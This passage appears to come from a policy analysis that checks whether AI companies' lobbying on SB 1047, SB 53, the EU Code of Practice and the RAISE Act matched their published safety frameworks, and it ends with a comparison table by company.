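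In June 2026, four months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic proposed letting the federal government block models that failed its tests. The two decisions are compatible, because a company may refuse to stop alone and still accept a rule that stops everyone. The proposal also contradicts any claim that the methods are too immature for binding rules, at least for the tests it relies on. But a company risks little by proposing a law that Congress may never pass, whereas the pledged pause would have hurt Anthropic directly.

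In September 2026 the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws suggested a way to address the competitive problem without waiting for Congress. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, describes an agreement in which the leading companies would pace development together and independent third parties would verify compliance. A company worried about rivals would have less reason to refuse a pause under such an agreement.

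Anthropic's reasons have otherwise been fairly steady. When it endorsed SB 53, it said that frontier safety is best handled at the federal level. The Future of Life Institute sees this as a departure, but Amodei had told Newsom much the same in August 2024, adding that he doubted Congress would act in time. On both Californian bills, Anthropic wanted a federal law but would accept a state law focused on transparency until there was one.

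### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and Google wrote against SB 1047 the following month. The framework covered biosecurity, cybersecurity and autonomy, which overlap with the harms in the bill, so Google had already promised some of the testing in the bill. Its registered position was "oppose unless amended", which suggests it could have accepted some version. Alice Friend of Google argued that the bill would hamper innovation without doing much about known risks. Her argument fits the framework if she meant present harms such as fraud or bias, because the framework dealt with dangers that models did not yet pose. It fits less well if she meant that safety protocols do little, since Google had just adopted one.

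Google's earlier lobbying in Brussels seems compatible with its framework, although the two placed responsibility on different parties. In Brussels, Google wanted the strictest duties to fall on businesses that use a model for high-risk purposes, while its framework made Google DeepMind responsible for testing its own models. The Brussels debate was then about uses such as screening job applicants, where the business knows the context better than the developer. Only the developer, however, can easily test before release whether a new model could help with biological weapons. Google has also preferred federal to state rules since at least 2025.

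Google's position on SB 53 is known mostly through TechNet, a trade association that represents it. According to the Future of Life Institute, TechNet argued that disclosure could expose trade secrets or worsen security vulnerabilities. Google had already published its framework voluntarily, and SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets. The argument may have been more important to other TechNet members, so it is weak evidence about whether Google was consistent.

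Meta opposed SB 1047 in June 2024 but did not publish a safety framework until February 2025, so there was no plan to check its position against at the time. It had made general promises, however, by joining the White House commitments in 2023 and by agreeing at Seoul, a month before its letter opposing the bill, to set thresholds for severe risk and publish a framework.

Rob Sherman of Meta complained that the bill would be "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", the Washington Examiner reported. Anthropic similarly argued that methods were immature, but it had written and tried a safety plan before asking for more freedom. Meta's later conduct weakens Sherman's point. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta lobbied especially against mandatory risk assessments before deployment, but eight months later, despite the lack of agreed standards, it based its own framework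 on assessing models and withholding high-risk ones. Sherman's concern about open models was stronger, because a voluntary framework cannot settle who is liable for versions that other people have fine-tuned.

Meta has consistently preferred voluntary rules to binding ones, with a partial exception for SB 53, which a spokesman called a step in the right direction. It refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, but in September 2026 it signed the White House accord, which has no legal force.

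### xAI and Microsoft

xAI had published no safety plan when Elon Musk supported SB 1047, and he was speaking for himself. The company's clearest choice came in 2025, when it signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code. That chapter asks for a safety framework, and xAI had already published a draft of one. The Future of Life Institute found no public position from xAI on SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act.

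Microsoft had not yet published a framework when it wrote to Californian lawmakers about SB 1047. It signed the EU's Code five months after publishing its Frontier Governance Framework.

### Companies against laws

In the table, "match" means a company accepted duties similar to those it had already promised. "Partial match" means it accepted only some of them, or resisted a law for reasons its plan does not contradict. "Mismatch" means it resisted duties it had promised and its reasons did not hold up later. "Insufficient evidence" means the company had no plan at the time, took no clear position, or acted only through a trade association. The EU column covers the Code of Practice because the companies' earlier lobbying mostly came before they had plans.

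| Company | Executive Order 14110 | EU AI Act (Code of Practice) | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partial match: praised the order and had promised similar tests, but described its commitments as voluntary | Match: signed a Code that asks for a framework like its own | Mismatch: had promised about half the duties, and did not seek the federal rules it said it preferred | Partial match: had published a framework, but asked California to accept substitutes for state rules | Match: welcomed RAISE and supported SB 315, having promised independent audits in 2023 |
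| Anthropic | Insufficient evidence: no clear position on the reporting rule | Match: signed, and said the Code resembled its own policy | Partial match: accepted a duty to write and follow a plan, but resisted checks on its content and never endorsed the bill | Match: endorsed a duty it already carried out | Match: criticised the first version of RAISE as too broad, then welcomed the final act and supported SB 315 |
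| Google DeepMind | Insufficient evidence: known only through trade associations | Partial match: signed, but objected to slow approvals and the exposure of trade secrets | Partial match: opposed the bill a month after publishing its framework, on economic grounds | Insufficient evidence: no registered position | Insufficient evidence: known only through trade associations |
| Meta | Insufficient evidence: known only through trade associations | Partial match: refused a Code that covered more risks than its framework, but gave legal uncertainty as a reason | Insufficient evidence: had published no framework | Partial match: had a framework and spoke well of the bill, but did not register support | Insufficient evidence: known only through trade associations |
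| xAI | Insufficient evidence: no known position | Match: signed the safety chapter, having drafted a safety plan | Insufficient evidence: Musk's support was personal, and xAI had no plan | Insufficient evidence: no public position | Insufficient evidence: no public position |
| Microsoft | Insufficient evidence: Brad Smith praised the order, but Microsoft had published no framework | Match: signed after publishing a framework | Insufficient evidence: had published no framework, and its reasons are not known | Insufficient evidence: no known position | Insufficient evidence: known only through a trade association |
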